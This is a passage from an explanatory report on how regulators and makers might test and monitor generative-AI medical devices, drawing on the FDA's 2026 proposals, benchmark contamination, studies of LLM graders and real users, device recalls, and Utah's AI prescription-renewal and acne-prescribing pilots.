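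The ladder fits a program that drafts radiology reports better than it fits the symptom app. Past patients answered a nurse's questions, not the app's, and shadow deployment has the same weakness. Tests with actors are therefore the first on the ladder to test the conversation itself. But an actor knows which symptoms matter and has rehearsed how to describe them, while someone having a heart attack may mention only indigestion.

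A prospective study of the app would have to be large. If 50 of 1,000 users had emergencies and the app caught all 50, its true miss rate could still be almost 6%. Lowering that limit to 1% would take 299 emergencies, all caught, or about 6,000 users. The study would also have to follow up the people whom the app told to stay at home. The FDA asked the public how makers should choose endpoints and sample sizes.

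It also asked what the device should be compared with. For open-ended answers, DHInsights' *FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026) quotes two of the agency's suggestions: a panel of qualified clinicians whose consensus reflects the standard of care, or "a median clinician in practice". WSGR adds a third possibility, the care people would probably get without the device, which may be no care at all.

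The choice of comparator could decide the result. If the app missed 8% of emergencies, it would fail against a panel that missed 3%, but pass against a typical clinician who missed 10% or people deciding for themselves who missed 25%. Comparing the app with people deciding for themselves is fair if its users would otherwise have guessed, but not if they would have phoned a nurse. An app that only matches the median clinician overall could still be wrong about patients whom almost any clinician would get right.

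### Whether the analogy with doctors holds

The idea of licensing clinical AI comes from the medical literature. Innolitics names three publications that the FDA cites: a licensure framework by Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel in *JAMA* (2026), an article by Patel and Blumenthal in *JAMA Health Forum* (2026), and one by Freyer and colleagues in *Nature Medicine* (2025). In the FDA's summary, two recent studies found generative AI "too broad, adaptive, and opaque" for the current device rules and proposed a system modelled on medical training, licensing examinations, supervised practice, periodic re-evaluation and public reporting.

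An examination of a few hundred questions can support a licence because examiners already know a great deal about what people can do. A candidate who can work out a child's dose of a dangerous drug can almost certainly also tell a child from an adult, remember what the parent said a minute ago and notice that the parent is confused. Examiners therefore don't test these abilities. A language model that answers the dosing question may lack any of them, so its score is evidence of fewer of the abilities it will need in practice.

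DHInsights reports that an early version of ChatGPT reached a passing score on the US medical licensing examination in 2023, but few people would have let it practise medicine. A human candidate with the same score would still have faced years of residency, where senior doctors saw her mistakes before they reached many patients. The FDA's two stages include no firm equivalent of residency. Shadow deployment hides the device's advice from everyone who might correct it, and a prospective study may not be required. Staged release, in which a clinician first approves every decision, is closer to a residency.

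Devices are easier to examine than doctors in some ways. A maker can test a device on a hundred thousand cases and repeat the whole examination after every update, which no licensing board could ask of a doctor. But a blind spot in a device affects everyone who uses it, not just one doctor's patients.

The best test of the analogy is whether high scores predict good results when people use the device, and the evidence is discouraging. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people in Britain written medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and where to seek care. Some used one of three language models, and a control group used whatever they normally would. Given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People using the same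 models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in less than 44.2%, no better than the control group.

Part of the loss occurred because people left out information when describing the problem, and part because they did not act on correct suggestions. Neither standard medical benchmarks nor conversations with simulated patients predicted these failures. The second result matters because the FDA is considering virtual patients for automated testing. The participants were acting out scenarios rather than feeling ill, and the models date from 2024. Newer models are much more capable and may ask better questions, so the gap could now be smaller. A maker would have to measure the gap with its own device and users.

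Doctors can also fail to use much of a model's ability, as in the trial where GPT-4 alone scored far higher than physicians with access to it. The eye test, which doesn't rely on a language model, also did worse in clinics than in the laboratory. Paragon Health Institute, a think tank, observes that AI devices often perform well in testing but less reliably on real patients whose data differ from the data used to develop the devices.

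This supports the FDA's decision to require a second stage. It is also a reason not to replace testing with real users with easier forms of confirmation when a device advises patients directly.

### Leaked questions

Medical schools keep their examination papers confidential, but many AI benchmarks are public, so a model's training data may have included the questions. *Performance Assessment Strategies for Generative AI Applications in Healthcare* (2025) notes that benchmarks typically use short-answer or multiple-choice questions on established datasets, a format that is easy to copy and memorise.

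This contamination can make a device look considerably more accurate than it is. If a model answers 80% of new questions correctly but 99% of those it has seen, and it has seen 30% of the test, it scores about 86%, so its error rate appears to be 14% instead of 20%. The maker may be unable to rule this out, because the FDA acknowledged in 2024 that the datasets behind generative models are so large that even the developers typically can't know everything in them.

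Researchers can look for signs of memorisation by altering the questions. Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, replaced the correct option in 68 questions with "none of the other answers". All six models did worse, by about 9 to 38 percentage points. The models may have relied on familiar patterns of question and answer. But people might also find the new option harder, so the drop doesn't directly measure contamination.

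According to Innolitics, the FDA recognises contamination as a weakness of public benchmarks, along with unrepresentative cases and saturation, where so many models score near the maximum that the test no longer distinguishes them. The agency asks whether independent organisations could keep secret test sets and run the examinations. That would help, but many devices send each input over the internet to another company's model, so the first examination would reveal the questions to that company. The examiners would then need either a contract that forbids training on the questions or a steady supply of new ones.

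Another proposal would give FDA reviewers information about the model itself. Its developer could voluntarily file confidential details with the agency, including where the training data came from and how the model performs in different groups of patients. Device makers could refer to this file with permission, but would still have to prove that their own devices were safe. The FDA admits that developers have little incentive to disclose so much.

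### Automatic graders

Marking is the expensive part of an open-ended examination. At the FDA's advisory meeting in November 2024, agency scientist Aldo Badano described three ways to evaluate generative devices: benchmarks, human experts, and other models acting as judges. The 2026 paper allows for models as judges. Innolitics quotes the FDA as writing that its expectations of independence "would still be applicable when the expert adjudicator is itself an LLM".

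*HealthBench* (2025), a benchmark from OpenAI, contains 5,000 health conversations with marking criteria written by 262 physicians. The model GPT-4.1 grades each answer against these criteria, and it agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with each other. But OpenAI made both GPT-4.1 and some of the models it grades, so this arrangement would not satisfy the FDA's condition for a device built on an OpenAI model.

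Innolitics, which sells regulatory services and has long argued for automatic graders, suggests having experts mark 1,000 reports to prepare a model that then does the marking. It has proposed checking the grader against an acceptance rate of more than 95%. That threshold is too weak when dangerous answers are rare. If 1 answer in 100 is dangerous, a grader that approves every answer still agrees with a perfect expert 99% of the time.

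A better check is to count how many dangerous answers the grader catches. Suppose 100 of 10,000 answers are dangerous and the grader catches half of them. The other 50 are among the 9,950 answers it approved, and an expert who rereads 200 of those at random has a 37% chance of finding none. So the maker should also plant known dangerous answers and measure what share the grader catches, just as it would plant faults to test a nurse.

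### Responses to the proposal

The FDA received more than 500 comments with widely differing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business federation, made the fullest objection from industry in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). The Chamber supports the two axes but objects that neither makers nor reviewers have a consistent basis for placing a device on them. It fears that small differences in wording could bring very different burdens, leading makers to design around the boundaries instead of the risks.

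The Chamber also rejects the word "competency", because a device that performs certain tasks well does not have a clinician's general ability. The evidence on real users supports this. In practice the disagreement may be small, since the FDA would choose the elements to suit a device's intended use. Lenz goes further and considers benchmarking and clinical confirmation essentially verification and validation under new names.

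The Chamber has a more mixed case against presuming that advice to patients is riskier. It argues that the risk depends on whether a qualified person reviews the output before anyone acts on it. A tool that prepares questions for a future appointment is indeed fairly harmless. But nobody reviews the symptom app's advice, and Bean and colleagues' participants did poorly even with good models.

Hospitals and doctors are more concerned about who is held responsible for mistakes. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that provider groups want technology companies to be responsible for safety and performance, since the companies are best equipped to evaluate their own products. This would be hard to reconcile with a maker's claim that the supervising doctor is the safeguard. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York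 University, told MedTech Dive that vendors should make sure their products keep working well, but that "that's not always happening". She welcomed the FDA's interest in monitoring devices after sale. The agency might accept less certainty before sale in exchange for such monitoring.

Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a group for young adults with chronic conditions, wants more oversight of chatbots, including those that companies do not market for health. The FDA's examination would not cover those chatbots, although people ask them medical questions every day.

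Companies differ in how much they need the guidance. Aidoc, which is developing a generative tool for chest X-rays, called it helpful but not critical. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at Honigman, said many others were keeping to uses the FDA doesn't regulate because "no one really wants to be the guinea pig". A government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the FDA had not authorised any generative device. UpDoc's maker says its cleared app uses language models, so the maker and the spokesperson may define "generative device" differently, perhaps because a locked algorithm sets the app's doses.

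Lawyers have raised the question of authority that the FDA set aside. In the United States, the states license doctors and the FDA regulates products. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts doubt the agency's power over devices that can perform a doctor's duties and worry about confusion between regulators. Lenz thinks the proposals for testing devices before sale fit existing processes, but the proposals for monitoring them afterwards may need new powers.

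The disagreement predates the paper. After the 2024 meeting, the trade association AdvaMed argued that the FDA's existing powers were sufficient, while the American College of Radiology wanted updated routes to market (Al-Faruque, 2025, *Stakeholders disagree over FDA’s regulatory approach to generative AI*). The FDA may decide individual cases before this disagreement is resolved. According to Covington, it authorised the first predetermined change control plans as early as 2020, several years before Congress gave it explicit authority. The first makers to submit generative devices could therefore negotiate the pass marks that later makers have to meet.

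## Evidence from devices in use

A trial of 500 sessions will probably miss a harm that occurs once in 10,000 sessions, but hospitals that run 200,000 sessions a year should see about 20 cases. Everyday use also involves people the maker never tested, such as a temporary nurse who has not seen the blood-pressure controller before. Some behaviour develops only because people get used to a device. For example, a patient may stop mentioning dizziness to a prescribing chatbot after learning that doing so leads to a doctor's appointment.

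Evidence from use comes mainly from five sources:

| Source | What it can show | Main gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adverse-event reports | Kinds of harm nobody expected | Many events go unreported, and nobody counts the uses that went well |
| Recalls | Faults serious enough for a company to act | Somebody has to find the fault first |
| Device logs | Doses, readings and changes of mode | The user's reasons, and often what happened to the patient |
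| Registries | Patients' outcomes over several years | Hospitals may leave out patients or the software version |
| Sampled review of outputs | Errors that have not yet hurt anyone | Small samples miss rare errors, and reviewers see only the record |

### Adverse-event reports

Manufacturers have to tell the FDA about deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have caused, and doctors and patients can send reports too. These reports can reveal that a problem occurs, but they are a poor guide to how often. Twelve reports of overdoses from the blood-pressure controller could come from 10,000 sessions or from a million, and staff might have reported only one overdose in ten. The number of reports can also rise because a news story prompted people to send them.

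Many reports contain too little information to tell whether the software was involved. For *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports*, Handley, Krevat and colleagues (2024) read 429 reports about AI-enabled devices. They judged 108 to be potentially related to the AI and couldn't tell for another 148.

Reports are even weaker as evidence about supervision. A report that reads "Patient found with low blood pressure, infusion running" omits when the pressure fell, what the screen showed and where the nurse was. An investigator would need the device's log, the patient's record and an interview to work out whether the nurse could have taken over in time.

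The FDA's notice of a 2024 insulin pump app recall describes a fault where the user's response mattered. Tandem's t:slim X2 pump adjusts insulin automatically and connects to a phone. Version 2.7 of the iPhone app could crash and restart repeatedly, and the extra Bluetooth traffic drained the pump's battery. When the battery ran out, the pump stopped delivering insulin. The FDA counted 224 injuries and no deaths.

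Testing only the dosing algorithm would have missed the problem, because the algorithm was not at fault. The pump warns users when its battery is low, so someone who recharged it promptly would have come to no harm. Tandem issued a corrected app and told users to watch the battery, particularly before sleep. A louder alarm would help only people who slept through the warning, and the total of 224 injuries doesn't show how many did, how many ignored it and how many had no charger with them.

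### Recalls of AI-enabled devices

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) checked 950 FDA-cleared devices against the agency's recall database. Companies had recalled 60 of them (6.3%), some more than once, in 182 recall events. Errors in diagnosis or measurement caused 109 of these events, and delayed or lost functions caused 44.

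About 43% of the recall events came within a year of clearance, roughly double the proportion for all 510(k) devices. This figure partly reflects the counting method, since one device could contribute many events, and a recently cleared device can only have had an early recall. The survival analysis avoids both problems by following each device to its first recall. In that analysis, companies recalled 3.4% of devices in the first year, about 1.5% a year over the next two, and less than 1% a year over the following two. Recalls therefore do seem to be more common soon after clearance, although the study left out software updates that companies had not labelled as recalls.

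Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). Devices from publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too soon. Alternatively, public companies may sell to more hospitals, so more people can notice a fault. A device may have no recalls because it is safe or because hardly anyone uses it.

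A second study gives weaker support for the link with validation. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Fraser and Caiani, 2026) found 43 recalled devices among 903. Devices with no information about clinical studies had an estimated 1.39 times the recall rate of those with published studies, but the 95% interval ran from 0.84 to 3.52, so there may be no difference. Devices with reports of incorrect use had about 3.3 times the recall rate of those without such reports, but this interval also just included no difference. If that link is real, it matters for supervision, because "incorrect use" may describe people responding to a device in ways its maker did not expect.

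### What insulin pumps record

Logs from closed-loop devices provide the denominator for calculating failure rates, because they include the hours when nothing went wrong. *One Year Real-World Use of the Control-IQ Advanced Hybrid Closed-Loop Technology* (Breton and Kovatchev, 2021) analysed a year of data from 9,451 people using the automatic version of the Tandem pump. Median time in the target glucose range rose from 63.6% to 73.6%. This is close to the gain in the 2019 trial of automated insulin delivery, where staff gave patients much more help.

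The median user spent 94.2% of the time in automatic mode, which leaves about 1.4 hours a day outside it. However, the researchers included only people with more than 12 months of data after starting automation, so the figure leaves out anyone who gave up early. *One Year Clinical Experience of the First Commercial Hybrid Closed-Loop System* (Lal, Basina and colleagues, 2019) followed people from their first day on an older Medtronic system. At 12 months, 26 of 79 had stopped using automatic mode, 16 of them because of trouble with the sensor. The two systems differ, so selection explains only part of the difference in results. Still, a maker testing whether people can live with a device has to count those who stop using it.

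A switch out of automatic mode is also ambiguous, because the user may have noticed a wrong dose and taken over, or the sensor may have lost its signal. A pump could prompt the user for a reason when she leaves automatic mode. Even a one-tap answer would make the log much more useful as evidence about takeovers.

The logs cover about 170 times as much use as the closed-loop group had in the 2019 trial. If severe hypoglycaemia occurred twice per 100 years of use, roughly 190 episodes would have happened that year. But the logs record that glucose was low, not whether the person needed someone else's help. To count those episodes, researchers would have to link the logs to hospital records or a registry.

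### AI prescription renewals in Utah

Conversational devices have no sensor that records a wrong answer, so a person has to review what they say. Utah is relying on this kind of review. A state office created in 2024 can temporarily waive certain rules so that companies can test AI, and it reports what it learns to the legislature (Utah Department of Commerce, 2026).

The first medical pilot began in January 2026 with Doctronic, a chatbot that renews prescriptions. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) describes the service. A patient picks one of about 190 medicines, including drugs for blood pressure, diabetes and asthma, answers some questions and pays $4. The chatbot checks a national pharmacy database for a valid prescription, then either sends the renewal to a pharmacy or passes the patient to a doctor.

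For each group of medicines, physicians check the system's responses to the first 250 requests before they go out and to the next 1,000 after they go out. The system then works alone unless its rules require a clinician, and reviewers check a random 10%, according to Fortune (2026). Even if the physicians found no errors and missed none, the error rate could be as high as 1.2% after 250 requests and 0.24% after 1,250.

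They did find errors. Early results appear in Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*:

| Result | Share |
| --- | --- |
| Cases in which the AI recommended renewal | 72% |
| Those recommendations that the first physician accepted | 91% |
| Those that the first or second physician accepted | 97% |
| The AI's refusals to renew that physicians thought appropriate | 69% |

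Doctronic has publicly cited 97% agreement with doctors, but 91% is the better figure for judging the AI. A second physician reviewed a case only when the first had asked for more information, so the second review could raise the agreement rate but never lower it. If second physicians had also reviewed the accepted renewals, they would probably have objected to some.

Both figures also share a weakness, because physicians judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If the chatbot failed to ask about a new symptom, the reviewer could easily miss it too. In a *JAMA Internal Medicine* article quoted by Nonalgorithmic, researchers note that public documents do not show that the system can see laboratory results, although some drugs on the list, such as the thyroid drug levothyroxine, require blood tests. They write that "rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see".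 The American College of Physicians also objected that agreement rates alone don't establish that the tool is safe to use independently.

Journalists obtained later figures from the state, covering January to September. Patients made 2,317 requests, and the AI completed fewer than 600. In 13 of the renewals that physicians reviewed, both reviewers disagreed with the AI and raised a safety concern. The error rate depends heavily on how many renewals the physicians reviewed. It would be 2.2% if they reviewed 600 and 0.6% if they reviewed 2,317. Doctronic reports no adverse events. The law firm Hooper Lundy says earlier incidents carried at most a "minor-to-moderate risk" to patients.

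The absence of harm is reassuring about the service as it ran, but most of the evidence comes from a period when a doctor could stop a bad renewal. Perrone (2026), in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, found that physicians were still reviewing every order in July. The pilot has also changed. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that several drugs had been removed from the list after safety concerns, and that the state thought the AI referred too many cases to doctors. If Doctronic loosens the referral rules in response, the AI will complete requests it used to refer to doctors, and the earlier agreement rates will not cover those requests.

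The state's medical licensing board learned of the pilot only after it had begun, and in April asked for it to be suspended. State officials refused because doctors were still checking each renewal. They said they could change or cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks, according to News From The States. The outlet also reported that an outside team had found possible weaknesses when users tried to mislead the system.

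The Utah Department of Commerce notes in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) that in ordinary practice, a covering clinician often approves renewals from a queue with little review of recent tests. The AI may be no worse than ordinary practice. To find out, the state would need to follow similar patients who renew in the usual way and compare how many in each group have side effects or run out of medicine.

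It would also need evaluators with no stake in the result. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* summarises a commentary by the law professor Michelle Mello, who praised the physician review but noted that no independent evaluation was planned. *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) reports that Utah announced outside evaluators in October. Nonalgorithmic writes that ten volunteer clinicians are now reviewing Doctronic's figures.

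### New prescriptions for acne

In October 2026 Utah went further and let an AI from Nolla Health issue first prescriptions for acne. It can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, describes three stages of review. The right-hand column assumes that reviewers find no errors and would have caught every one:

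| Patients | Physician's role | Highest error rate still plausible at the end of the stage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 to 100 | Approves each prescription before it goes out | 3% |
| 101 to 500 | Reviews each decision afterwards | 0.6% |
| After 500 | Checks a weekly sample | Depends on the sample |

The first stage protects patients, while the second mostly produces information. Seeing 100 approvals without an error cannot rule out an error rate of 3%. At that rate, 12 of the next 400 patients would get a wrong prescription before anyone reviewed it.

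If reviewers catch only half the errors, the limits double to 6% and 1.2%. A physician who has approved 80 sensible prescriptions in a row may not study the next one closely. The company could measure this by having some physicians choose a treatment before they see the AI's choice.

A small weekly sample is a slow way to detect a change for the worse. Suppose the AI treats 200 patients a week, a physician checks 20 of them, and an update causes 4 wrong prescriptions a week. Each week's sample has about a one in three chance of including an error. After seven weeks and 28 wrong prescriptions, there is still a 5% chance that no sample has included one. It would be better to check every prescription for a week or two after each update, then return to sampling.

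Acne is a sensible place to try this because a poor choice of cream will usually irritate the skin or fail to work, and the patient will soon notice. In October, the pilot was too new to have informative results.

The state's contract with Nolla also gives patients more protection than Doctronic's terms of service do. Doctronic's terms cap damages and require individual arbitration, according to the *JAMA Internal Medicine* article. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) forbids Nolla to limit its liability for harm from the AI's outputs, and requires the company to show its terms to the state before launch. The agreement lasts 12 months, does not endorse the product and leaves federal law in force. (Doctronic's executives wouldn't tell a reporter whether they had sought the FDA's permission.)

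### Less certainty before release

The FDA raises a similar choice for the whole country in its August 2026 discussion paper. According to Arnold & Porter, the agency asks whether it could sometimes accept more uncertainty about a generative device's benefits and risks at authorisation in return for more robust monitoring afterwards. Monitoring could include repeating the benchmark tests, having clinicians review samples of outputs, and watching for declining performance.

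The case for this is fairly strong where further testing before release would reveal little. If a harm occurs once in 50,000 uses, a trial of 2,000 patients will almost certainly miss it, just as a trial of 1,000 would. Delay can also harm patients. If the blood-pressure controller prevents five strokes in every 10,000 sessions and causes at most one, each year of extra trials means at least four more strokes per 10,000 sessions than if the device were in use. This argument depends on good evidence that the device prevents those five strokes, so the maker still has to show that it works.

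Lenz cites a precedent in earlier FDA guidance, which said that data collected after release could allow the agency to authorise a device when questions about its effectiveness remained. In her experience, the FDA has been reluctant to do this. The precedent also concerns effectiveness rather than safety. An ineffective device may waste money and delay better treatment, while an unsafe one injures people directly.

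The FDA's current TEMPO pilot goes beyond that precedent. According to MedTech Dive, it exempts companies from the requirement for authorisation before sale while they collect data from real use. One participant is Limbic, which makes the therapy agent Unpacked.

The main objection to collecting safety evidence from devices in use is that patients bear the risk while it is collected. People who join a trial consent to uncertainty, and an ethics committee decides whether that uncertainty is reasonable. Someone who renews a prescription for $4 may not know that the service is still collecting evidence about its own safety. The company earns money in the meantime and has little reason to hurry a study that might resolve the uncertainty. The record on recalls supports this worry. In the study by Lee and colleagues, 59% of recall events were still open when the researchers stopped counting, 20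 of them after more than three years.

Reed and colleagues argue that supervision after the fact becomes an ineffective way to manage risk when AI acts autonomously. They studied other sectors, but their reasoning applies to a medical device that can repeat a mistake with thousands of patients before anyone reviews the first case.

### Conditions for a fair trade

Three conditions would go a long way towards answering the objection: a stopping rule, fast detection and the power to withdraw the device.

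The regulator and maker should write the stopping rule before release, when neither knows whom it will favour. For the acne pilot, they might agree to stop if reviewers find three wrong prescriptions in 500. This rule would stop the pilot about 88% of the time if the true error rate were 1%, and needlessly about 8% of the time if the rate were an acceptable 0.2%. A rule for the blood-pressure controller might allow no more than one preventable death. According to Crowell & Moring, the FDA asked for public comment in September 2025 on measuring AI devices in use, including what should trigger a reassessment. The FDA has not set such triggers.

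Detection matters because people continue to use a faulty device while somebody investigates. Suppose 50,000 patients use a device once a week, and an update causes serious harm in 1 in 10,000 uses, or about five people a week. The maker withdraws the update after three confirmed cases, but confirming a case takes four weeks, so about 23 people are harmed before the withdrawal. If the maker had released the update gradually, starting with only 2,000 patients, the third case would have taken about 15 weeks to appear, but only about four people would have been harmed before the withdrawal.

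Makers can also detect some changes before anyone is hurt. A maker that builds on another company's language model could run the same few hundred test conversations every night and halt the service if the answers shift. This would probably catch an unannounced update to the model but not a change in the patients. Lenz observes that the FDA's quality rules call for new verification after release when the design changes, so a decline in performance without a design change could go unnoticed.

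It is unsettled who does the monitoring, and the FDA asks how to divide the work among makers, clinicians, hospitals and professional societies. Kayla Cristales, a lawyer at Haynes Boone, told MedTech Dive that the agency may end up "heavily relying on the companies themselves". Companies have to be involved because they hold the logs, but someone else should choose which cases to review and be the first to see the results.

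Withdrawal works best when it doesn't depend on the regulator taking action. Tinglong Dai, a researcher on the 2025 recall study, said in a university news release quoted by Optometry Times (2025) that regulators should either require proper human studies first or grant "approvals that expire unless the evidence shows they actually work". A device with an ordinary clearance stays on sale until somebody acts against it, whereas a company with an expiring clearance can no longer sell its device if it fails to collect the evidence. Utah's 12-month agreement with Nolla has this advantage.

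Withdrawing a device also has to be safe in practice. If a hospital has cut its nursing staff because every bed has a blood-pressure controller, switching the controllers off could kill patients. A hospital that takes part in such a trade should therefore keep enough nurses who can still adjust the drug by hand.

Even with these conditions, the trade suits some devices much better than others. Acne creams cause mostly mild harm that appears quickly, so monitoring can catch it in time. The blood-pressure controller can kill a patient within minutes, so its maker should have to settle most safety questions beforehand. The eye test's harm is too slow and hidden for complaints to reveal it in time, so clinics would need to send a random sample of the patients it clears to a specialist.
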